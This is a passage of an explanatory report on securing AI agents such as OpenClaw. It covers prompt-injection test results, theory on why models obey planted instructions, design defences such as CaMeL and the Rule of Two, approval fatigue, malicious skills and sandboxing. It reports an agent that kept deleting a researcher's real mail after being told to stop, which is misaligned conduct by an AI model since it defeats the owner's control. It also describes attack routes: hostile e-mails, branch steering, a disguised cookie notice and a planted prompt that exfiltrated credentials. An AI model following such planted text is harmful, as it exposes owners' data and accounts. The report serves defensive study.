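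The assumption of independence can also fail in the attacker's favour, because people learn from each failure and a later try may have a better chance than the first. In the competition, successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 jumped when participants found an approach that worked in many scenarios, but for most models the share of attempts that succeeded stayed roughly constant. Outside a test, repeated attempts also carry risks for the attacker that the formula leaves out, since a mail service may block the sender or the owner may notice a strange message.

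### From test results to real attacks

Participants in the competition had advantages that most attackers lack. They knew which action to cause, saw the whole conversation, and could read the agent's reply after every attempt. Someone who sends a hostile e-mail to a stranger's agent usually sees nothing unless the attack works. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

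Calling these rates an upper bound is too strong, however. They are averages over all participants, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a skilled attacker would probably do better than the average. Knowing the set-up may also matter less than it seems, since Debenedetti and colleagues found it helped their attacks only slightly. An attacker can also learn a good deal about OpenClaw without access to the victim, because the software is public and anyone can practise on their own copy.

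Simulated tasks can overstate or understate the risk of prompt injection. They often leave out approval prompts, mail filters and other safeguards that would stop some attacks. They also leave out the long histories, saved memories and dozens of installed skills that give a real attacker more places to plant text. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this problem among the limits of its alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", which is also true of injection tests.

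A few hundred people produced 8,648 successful attacks in three weeks, but publicly known cases in which a planted instruction harmed an agent's owner are rare. One explanation is that criminals have easier methods, such as persuading people to install malware, as the ClawHavoc attackers did. Another is that hijackings go unnoticed, which is plausible because thousands of the competition's attacks were hidden from the user. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they measure only how often an agent obeys a hostile instruction once it has read one. Estimating harm would also require knowing how many such instructions agents encounter in ordinary use.

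## Theory: why models follow planted instructions, and designs that limit the damage

Attacks succeeded against every model in the Gray Swan competition, and many security researchers doubt that training alone will ever prevent all such attacks, because of how language models read text. If the researchers are right, an owner can't count on the model to refuse every planted instruction, and the damage depends largely on what the agent can do after obeying one.

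### Orders and material in one stream

The argument goes back to Greshake and colleagues' *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once an application feeds a model text from outside sources, an attacker can affect the application's user without access to the conversation. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat and on applications they built.

The case against a complete cure through training has three premises:

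1. A model receives its orders and its material (the mail, pages and files it works on) as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks who has authority. A label such as "untrusted content" is also made of tokens, and the model has only learned to give it some weight.
3. Training uses a finite number of examples, but an attacker can phrase an instruction in endlessly many ways.

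It follows that training can make obedience to planted text rarer but can't guarantee that it never happens.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because all it does with its input is predict the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of this kind.

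Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the cause but worries that the name leads developers to expect a fix that doesn't exist.

The second premise is the most open to dispute, since position, wording and labels give a model clues about where text came from. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that such clues can't be enough. They ask how well any method could tell whether text is trusted from a model's internal representation of it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of representation. TV is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed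 identically. At a TV of 0.98, even the best method would be wrong 1% of the time.

The proof has gaps. Overlap is obvious for single words, since "the" starts with the same representation in an order and in an e-mail. But a model's decisions depend on words in context, and Pant and colleagues assume that those overlap too instead of proving it. Their standard of security is also odd, because it requires a model to make exactly the same decisions about two texts with the same meaning. A tiny difference in probability counts as a failure, while a model that obeyed planted orders in every wording would pass. The theorem lends some support to the view that a model can't guarantee its own safety, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply if something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

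Even a label that perfectly identified which text has authority wouldn't settle which outside instructions an agent should follow, since some are legitimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem. It adds that an attacker could still do harm with false data, for example by changing a value that the agent passes to a tool.

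### Whether the remaining risk is tolerable

Developers can reply that a guarantee is unnecessary. They train models to rank instructions so that a user's request takes priority over anything on a web page, and newer models generally resist planted instructions better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without extra safeguards. None succeeded when an automated check also reviewed the agent's actions.

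These rates are very low, but Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Zero successes in 720 attempts are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent. Willison objects to such figures because attackers look for the cases that get through, so he considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a security failure. David C is more pragmatic and suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

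So the disagreement is largely about what the agent can do. Most people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong line in a summary, but not the same chance of losing every password on the computer, particularly if the attacker can try again by sending another e-mail. An OpenClaw agent with its default permissions is much closer to the second case.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure has an older name in computer security, the confused deputy problem. Someone who lacks the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. Suppose a program has permission to write to a company's billing records and lets any user choose where to save their results. A user who isn't allowed to change the billing records can choose them as the save location, and the program will use its own permission to overwrite them.

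Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check the permissions of whoever made the request. Better checks on the sender could fix ClaudeBleed, for example, in which one browser extension used the powers of another. The problem is harder to fix when a model has read a hostile e-mail, because nothing in its later tool requests shows that the idea came from a stranger. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model.

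One such safeguard is to lower a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing, an idea David C takes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who sends an e-mail has no right to read the owner's calendar, so an agent reading that e-mail shouldn't have that right either. The separate reader agent that OpenClaw's maintainers recommend follows this idea. Applied strictly, however, the rule would also prevent much of what people want from an assistant, such as answering a stranger who asks when the owner is free.

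### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test of whether a hijacked agent could steal data. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The ability to send information out is hard to remove, because an agent can leak data by loading an image or by giving its user a link to click. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by closing the outgoing route, but they can't do this for people who combine tools from many sources, as OpenClaw users do.

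Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Meta counts changes as well as outgoing messages, which is an important difference from the trifecta.

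An OpenClaw agent might read its owner's mail, check the calendar, send invitations, and report on Telegram. Such an agent has every property on both lists. The table shows what happens if the owner removes one.

| Removed | How | What the owner gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Only mail from known contacts reaches the agent | Help with mail from strangers | An attacker writes from a contact's stolen account |
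| Private data | The agent gets its own mailbox and calendar, with nothing sensitive in them | Most of the help with daily life | A planted instruction makes the agent send spam |
| Changes and outgoing messages | The agent only reads, and reports to its owner | Automatic booking | A planted instruction puts false information in the report |

The trifecta doesn't cover sabotage. If the owner blocks every way for data to leave but lets the agent delete mail, a planted instruction can still empty the mailbox. The Rule of Two covers this case because it counts deletion as a change.

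Neither covers an agent that goes wrong without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and continued after the researcher told it to stop. An agent that reads only trusted mail satisfies the Rule of Two and could still do this. Meta lists agent mistakes among the problems its rule doesn't solve.

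OpenClaw's memory creates another gap, because Meta applies its rule to a single session and assumes that the next one starts with an empty context. An OpenClaw agent can save planted text in a session where it cannot act and read that text again in one where it can. To follow the rule properly, an owner would have to treat the agent's memory as untrusted from the first time the agent reads a stranger's words.

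### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents any model that has read outside text from deciding which tools to use. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which splits the agent into a privileged model that plans the task and never sees outside content, and a quarantined model that reads that content and has no tools.

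Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last e-mail and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. It works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, finds the address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
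2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no model in it, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and attaches tags that record where the e-mail came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an e-mail address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the e-mail, because one comes from the other.
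5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy for outgoing mail. If the owner already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the owner.

The tags correct a flaw in the original two-model design. Text planted in the e-mail couldn't have triggered a tool call, but it could have made the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model's plan would then have sent the message to the attacker, even though its steps were unchanged.

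*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means outside data can't add steps to the plan. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, because the planner never reads it. The policies add a second protection by limiting where data may go, but this protection depends on how well someone has written them. Willison regards CaMeL as the first credible defence that doesn't just add more AI, but is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

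### What CaMeL assumes and leaves open

CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions, the tool descriptions and the output of some tools. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can persuade a user to pass on a harmful request. The objection applies directly to OpenClaw, which by default keeps a stranger's text when an approved person quotes it. Unless OpenClaw separated the quotation from the request, CaMeL's planner would treat both as the owner's words.

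Outside data can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program takes different steps depending on whether a page shows a warning, whoever controls the page can choose which steps run, which researchers call branch steering. The guarantee also doesn't make a summary true, since the quarantined model may still follow instructions in a hostile e-mail when writing it.

Tallam and Miller also describe subtler leaks. If a secret number determines how many times a program repeats a harmless web request, anyone who can count the requests learns the number, even though the agent never sent it.

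Some tasks don't fit CaMeL's design. A user who asks an agent to do whatever an e-mail requests wants outside text to determine the plan, which CaMeL is built to prevent. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, introduces a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this restriction. Their designs make agents safer by leaving them unable to solve arbitrary tasks. That trade-off is sensible for a company building a booking assistant, but people choose OpenClaw largely because it will attempt almost anything.

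### The cost, and later versions

Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, but their reference for the figure points to an unrelated paper. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. Twenty-two tasks failed because the small model's plans didn't do what the user had asked. Both CaMeL and the extended version blocked another 17 on security grounds.

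Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL's effect on task completion more directly by running five models with and without it on a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off the data policies, so the drop came from the fixed plan alone. The drop seems to shrink as models get better at planning, though 13 points is still a lot for an assistant that people use every day.

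The planner also has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues first had to add a description of each tool's output format. That is a modest job for one company's product, but OpenClaw's tools come from thousands of strangers, and somebody would have to write and check the descriptions.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the planner writes out alternatives for everything the agent might encounter. The average plan grew to about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also shows that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could steer the agent to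 an attacker's site through a branch written for real cookie notices. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a later design that checks even tightly restricted answers from the screen-reading model against trusted evidence before using them.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check before the program runs. It can enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a person's approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote, whereas a simplified CaMeL caught one. They deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result is weak evidence of how often either would fail in practice. The clearer benefit is that the agent rejects a bad plan before starting it, rather than partway through.

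The most relevant follow-up for OpenClaw concerns agents that pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents CaMeL's protection and found that the group was still vulnerable, even though each agent followed its own rules. One agent fetched hostile text from a database, another summarised it in a message, and the third treated the whole message as its user's request. The researchers propose sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the tags attached when data moves between agents.

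On their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with the separate channels. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents exploited the handover. OpenClaw's recommended reader agent depends on a similar handover, so it reduces the risk but doesn't provide CaMeL's guarantee.

### Human approval

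Several of these designs ask a person to decide when the rules can't settle a case. This helps because text that misleads the model won't necessarily mislead the person. But an approval prompt can stop a harmful action only if it shows what is wrong and the person reads it, and there is now fairly good evidence that both conditions often fail.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

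One study tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt showed the full history in chronological order, and 24.2% when it linked the relevant steps to the consequence. The difference between the two history prompts could be due to chance, but showing more information substantially reduced unsafe approvals. Median decision time rose from about 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33 with the linked history, and people approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than an owner who sees one bad request in a thousand.

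Usage data support the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These figures are harder to interpret, because a careful person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 prompts.

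An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so people at work might do better. Still, the testers' rate of 13.6% is so low that even a large correction would leave most of the dangerous commands approved. The automated check also missed 17% of 52 real cases, in an earlier Anthropic evaluation, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

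Some people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so an agent shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

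One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who sees five requests may protect a system better than one who sees three hundred, because attention runs out. In Yan's experiment with 113 non-programmers, some participants judged every action, while others first set standing rules to allow, ask about or forbid each kind of action. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants who set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested behaviour.

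The rules failed mainly because people put off deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the agent's requests. A person approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The groups differed in other ways too, so this doesn't refute the case for fewer prompts, but it suggests that what people are asked matters as much as how often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests, perhaps because people judge a whole plan more carefully than a single command.

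Approval prompts are off by default in OpenClaw, and they are probably best used for a few actions that are hard to undo or that send data to someone new. An owner who turns on a prompt for every command will get some protection at first but much less by the end of the week. This decline also weakens the Rule of Two, because its exception for agents with all three properties often depends on the same kind of approval.

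### Malicious add-ons

All of these protections assume that the attacker supplies text or data and that the tools work as intended. A malicious add-on breaks that assumption. CaMeL's interpreter treats a tool as a name, some inputs and a result. It checks the inputs before the tool runs, but it can't check what the tool's code does with them.

CaMeL would not have stopped the postmark-mcp attack. If a user asks an agent running under CaMeL with that MCP server installed to email a colleague, the plan contains one step that sends mail and the colleague's address passes the policy, so the interpreter runs the tool. The tool's own code then sends the attacker a hidden copy. The plan is still what the user wanted, so control-flow integrity holds, but the attacker can read the mail. A person who approved the message would have seen nothing wrong either.

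The plan has even less control over code that runs outside any tool call. An install script runs before the agent receives a request, and the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. If such code has the user's full rights, it may even be able to change the policies or the interpreter. Hossain and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can't alter the user's policy or the components that record and block actions. That assumption is reasonable for a hostile e-mail but not for a program running under the user's account.

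A skill that contains only instructions can cause a different problem, because the planner needs to know what the skill is for and how to use it. If the planner reads the skill's text as trusted, a harmful instruction can enter the original plan, and CaMeL will carry it out unless its data policies block it. If the planner treats the text as untrusted and never reads it, the skill can't teach the agent anything new. So either someone has to check the skill before installation, or the policies have to be strict enough to contain a harmful plan.

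To limit what malicious code can do, an owner needs a boundary that the operating system enforces on the program itself. OpenClaw's optional containers provide one, though Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* quotes the project's warning that they are "not a perfect security boundary".

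## Sandboxing: how it works and how it has held up in tests

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. If the owner's keys are outside the sandbox, neither a malicious script nor a model following instructions in a hostile e-mail can read them. Sandboxing is therefore useful against both supply-chain compromises and hijacking, and it works without detecting the attack.

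Most sandboxing techniques are older than agents, and the established ones have a good record. Most of the published failures involve newer software that companies built around these techniques, or access that someone had deliberately allowed.

### Kinds of sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the user's account has permission. An agent without a sandbox has all its owner's permissions, so the kernel grants almost every request. A sandbox either restricts which requests the kernel grants or adds another layer between the program and the kernel.

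The table runs roughly from the weakest separation to the strongest. WebAssembly comes last because it suits single tools rather than a whole agent.

| Kind | What it shares with the host | Main cost | Where agents use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules on one process | The kernel, and often most files for reading | Very little delay, but each operating system needs its own version | Codex, Claude Code |
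| Container | The kernel | Set-up work, and programs missing from the container | OpenClaw (optional), NanoClaw, OpenHands |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower system functions, and some programs fail | Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Memory, start-up time and harder monitoring | OpenClaw on Unikraft, Claude Cowork |
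| Separate computer | Only the network and any accounts in use on both | A second machine to pay for and maintain | OpenClaw's remote option |
| WebAssembly | The program that runs the tool | Developers have to build tools specially | IronClaw |

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, uses the lightest kind of sandbox. OpenAI explains that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and that any program the command starts inherits them. A script therefore can't get around the rules by launching another program. macOS and Linux have suitable tools for this, but Windows didn't, so OpenAI built its own for Windows.

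Claude Code has a similar sandbox. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, commands can read files but can write only inside the working folder, and they have no network access by default. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a stricter arrangement on Linux, in which only the folders on a list are visible to a command, so it can't find or read a file of cloud passwords stored elsewhere on the computer.

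A container gives a program its own files, processes and network connections, but the host's kernel still handles its requests, so a serious kernel flaw can let the program escape. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which predates version 2.0, if the owner turns on sandboxing, the agent's tools run in a Docker container unless the owner chooses another method. The gateway and the plugins that run in it stay outside the container. The standard container doesn't include Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, so some skills need a larger one.

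Some people run the gateway in a container. The gateway then needs Docker's control channel to start containers for the tools, and a program with access to that channel can usually take over the host. This arrangement therefore protects less than it seems to, although OpenClaw keeps the channel out of the sandboxes.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, adds a second kernel layer. It handles most of a container's requests itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel, which leaves an attacker fewer flaws to exploit. Anthropic uses it when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service. That code never touches the user's computer, and its files last for one session. OpenClaw doesn't list gVisor among its options, but Docker can run containers with it.

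A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Amazon's open-source Firecracker simulates as little hardware as possible so that a small virtual machine can start in a fraction of a second. Unikraft's *Sandboxes* describes a small virtual machine that holds the whole OpenClaw gateway and everything the agent runs. This protects the files on the owner's computer but does much less to protect the gateway's credentials, because a malicious skill is in the same virtual machine.

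Anthropic ran into practical problems with virtual machines. Its desktop assistant, Claude Cowork, at first ran entirely inside one, so the whole product failed if the virtual machine didn't start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out and kept only code execution inside. Cowork's virtual machine also hides its contents from the monitoring software that companies install on staff computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but can't watch activity live.

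OpenClaw can also send the agent's commands to a separate computer. The owner then can't use OpenClaw's sandboxed browser, and OpenClaw doesn't automatically copy back changes the agent makes on that computer. Using a second computer protects the files on the first, but not the accounts the owner signs in to on the second. If both are on the same home network, one may still be able to reach the other.

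WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that start with no access to files or the network. The program that runs them has to supply every function they may use. This suits a tool with one narrow job, such as converting a document. IronClaw, an open-source agent framework, runs outside tools this way. Most existing skills would need a lot of rewriting to run in WebAssembly, because their scripts expect an ordinary operating system with a command line.

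The order in the table is only a rough guide, because a virtual machine with access to the owner's whole home folder protects less than a container with access to one folder of invoices.

### Network access, folders and credentials

A sandboxed program with open internet access can still send out everything it can read. OpenClaw's containers therefore have no network access by default. Without it, a skill can't install a package or call an online service, so many owners will need to allow some connections.

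A short list of permitted addresses is better than opening the network completely. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, blocks all outgoing connections by default. According to Red Hat, which supports OpenShell on its AI platform, the software also turns blocked connections into suggested rules with confidence scores. The suggestions save work, but if a hijacked agent tries to reach an attacker's server, the software could suggest permitting that connection and a hurried administrator could approve it.

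Even a short list of permitted addresses can allow too much. Outsiders reported to Anthropic that a planted file could make Cowork send a user's documents to another person's Anthropic account. The network filter let the documents through because Cowork has to contact Anthropic to work. The company changed the filter to accept only requests with the session's own credentials. Anthropic concludes that permitting an address means permitting every function available there. The same is true of a mail provider, a chat service or a code-hosting site, where an attacker can usually open an account in minutes.

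Once the sandbox is on, OpenClaw's default for file access is also strict. Tools work in a separate folder instead of the agent's real workspace. The owner can give them read-only or read-write access to the real workspace and can add other folders from the computer. OpenClaw blocks several folders that commonly hold credentials, and it checks where a path actually leads before allowing it.

OpenClaw also advises owners who share a folder of secrets with the sandbox to make it read-only unless the agent needs to change it. That would stop a malicious skill from altering a key, but the skill could still read it and send it out. Read-only access is more useful for documents and source code, where the main worry is damage. Cowork has a sensible middle setting that lets the agent write files but not delete them.

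Programs often need credentials to do their jobs. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox don't inherit the keys the gateway was started with, so if a skill needs a key, OpenClaw recommends supplying it to the container. Other programs in that container can then read the key, and by default all of an agent's conversations share one container.

A safer design keeps the key outside the sandbox and adds it to a request on its way out. In OpenShell, the agent contacts a local address without a key, and a separate program adds the model provider's key before passing the request on. onecli, an open-source credential gateway, gives agents access to other services without showing them the keys. Cowork keeps the user's login in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. Cowork's virtual machine gets a temporary token with fewer rights, which can be cancelled without affecting that login.

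Red Hat's statement that "there is nothing to exfiltrate" from a compromised agent is true of the keys, but not of the documents the agent can read. A hijacked agent can also use a key it can't see. If the outside program adds the accounting key to every request, the agent can delete every invoice in the account. The owner gets more protection by lending the credential for a single action, such as one payment to a named supplier.

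Apache Magpie has a similar trade-off. It runs GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox so that the tool can use its token without the agent being able to read the token. But the agent can still use the tool, and the sandbox doesn't limit what the tool does.

### What the owner gets by default

OpenClaw 2.0, from August 2026, has a sandbox for untrusted code, but it is off by default, and the local secret store isn't encrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The ClawBeat piece is a machine-written summary of a review in The Register.

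The missing encryption is the less serious of the two problems. Encryption would protect the secrets on a stolen disk or in a backup, but it would offer less protection against a malicious skill that runs with the owner's rights, because the gateway must be able to decrypt the secrets and the skill may be able to use the same key. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends storing the secrets in the operating system's keychain instead. It also warns that other users of the same computer may be able to read the folder where OpenClaw keeps its data.

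Version 2.0 improved some defaults. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the set-up program now refuses to create a network installation that needs no login. This should reduce the number of gateways that strangers can control. The same program searches the computer for the owner's existing AI accounts, including ChatGPT and Claude logins and provider keys. That is convenient, but it also shows how easily any program with the owner's rights can find them.

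OpenClaw's developers state that the access controls on shared sessions are not a security boundary. Private mode keeps the conversation out of the normal saved transcript, but the model provider still receives every message and the agent's tools can still change files.

Owners who turn on the sandbox must also choose which conversations it covers. One setting covers all of them. Another covers group chats and other channels but leaves the owner's main conversation on the host. OpenClaw's shortest example uses this second setting. It makes sense against strangers who message the agent, but it gives no protection when the owner asks the agent to summarise the inbox, because the agent then reads strangers' mail in the main conversation with its full rights. A further setting lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox even when it is on.

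Codex has the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, it can normally read files, edit the current project and run routine commands there, but has to ask before doing anything beyond that. The user can remove these limits only by choosing full access. OpenAI treats the sandbox and the approval prompts as separate controls. The sandbox sets the limits, and the approval prompts determine when the agent may ask to cross them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, which leaves people fewer requests to approve without reading.

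The defaults differ for a practical reason. A programming agent does most of its work in one folder, so a boundary around that folder rarely gets in the way. An OpenClaw agent is meant to work across the owner's mail, calendar, browser and files, and an owner who finds that half the skills can't connect to anything may turn the sandbox off. But a general assistant can start with more protection than OpenClaw does, as other products do.

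NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw, runs its agents in containers by design. VentureBeat judged that it has a smaller attack surface than OpenClaw 2.0 and may suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary. NVIDIA's NemoClaw keeps OpenClaw but runs it inside OpenShell, so the agent starts with no outgoing connections and restricted file access. Owners can also run OpenClaw's tools in OpenShell without NemoClaw, but OpenClaw's sandboxed browser doesn't work there yet.

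OpenAI, where Steinberger works, runs persistent agents of this kind with Codex's sandbox, separate control services and an identity for each agent, rather than relying on OpenClaw's defaults. Companies without such a system often refuse to use OpenClaw at all. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) writes that most organisations' IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw by default, and announces a version for sensitive environments. That version had not reached its first full release as of late September.

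### One malicious skill in three configurations

Suppose an owner installs a skill that sorts invoices. It works, but its script also searches for passwords and keys and sends them to the publisher's server. The skill needs a folder of invoices and a key for an online accounting service, but the computer also holds the owner's cloud keys and browser sessions, as well as OpenClaw's secret store.

In the first configuration there is no sandbox. In the second, the script runs in a container that can access only the invoice folder but can connect to any internet address, and the owner has put the accounting key inside the container. In the third, the container can connect only to the accounting service, and a program outside the container adds the key to each request.

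| | No sandbox | Container with open network | Container with restricted network and no stored credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud keys, browser sessions, secret store | Exposed | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| Accounting key | Stolen | Stolen | Can't be copied, but the script can use it while it runs |
| Invoices | Can be stolen, changed or deleted | Can be stolen, changed or deleted | Can't go to the publisher's server, but the script can change or delete them if the folder is writable |
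| Other devices on the home network | Reachable | Often reachable | Out of reach |
| Clean-up | Replace every credential and probably reinstall the system | Replace the accounting key and delete the container | Delete the container, then check the invoices and the accounting records |

Moving from no sandbox to a container provides most of the benefit. The owner loses one key and some invoices instead of every account on the computer, and can delete the container without wondering what else the script left behind. Restricting the network and keeping the accounting key outside the container protects that key too. The failed connection to an unknown server can also appear in a log, which gives the owner a chance to notice the attack.

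The safety of the third configuration still depends on how narrow the permitted service is. If the accounting service lets users share invoices with any e-mail address, the script may be able to send them out that way. The owner could prevent this by having the outside program allow uploads but block sharing.

If the owner had instead installed the same code as an OpenClaw plugin, it could have reached almost everything in the first column even with the sandbox on, because plugins run in the gateway, which stays outside the container. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, often broke after updates, and sometimes needed other programs on the computer. It now treats them like any other software the user chooses to install. By contrast, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running an MCP server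 in Codex's sandbox.

### Tests and published flaws

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a small test of OpenClaw 2026.9.3 in which the agent, with the sandbox off, read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace. The agent refused to create one file there, but the refusal came from the model, not from an enforced boundary. The test used one computer and a very small model, so the refusal is weak evidence of how other models would behave. OpenClaw's own security check flagged the set-up as critical because a small model had web access and no sandbox.

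Anthropic's internal exercise in February 2026 is stronger evidence that stopping some attacks requires a boundary outside the model. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told it to send out cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. By comparison, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's prompt injection test succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's answers.

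The difference is so large mainly because the request in the exercise came from the user, and Anthropic's protections for the model screen for actions the user didn't ask for. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outgoing connection would have prevented the theft in all 25 attempts. People who copy set-up instructions for a skill into their agent take the same risk.

Sandboxes also have flaws. On 25 August 2026, NVIDIA published fixes for 18 flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that two of them, both in OpenShell, had a severity of 9.9 out of 10. One let a program escape from the sandbox, and the other let OpenShell create a sandbox with forbidden settings. A less severe flaw let a program on Linux bypass the network rules. Owners had to install the updates to get the fixes.

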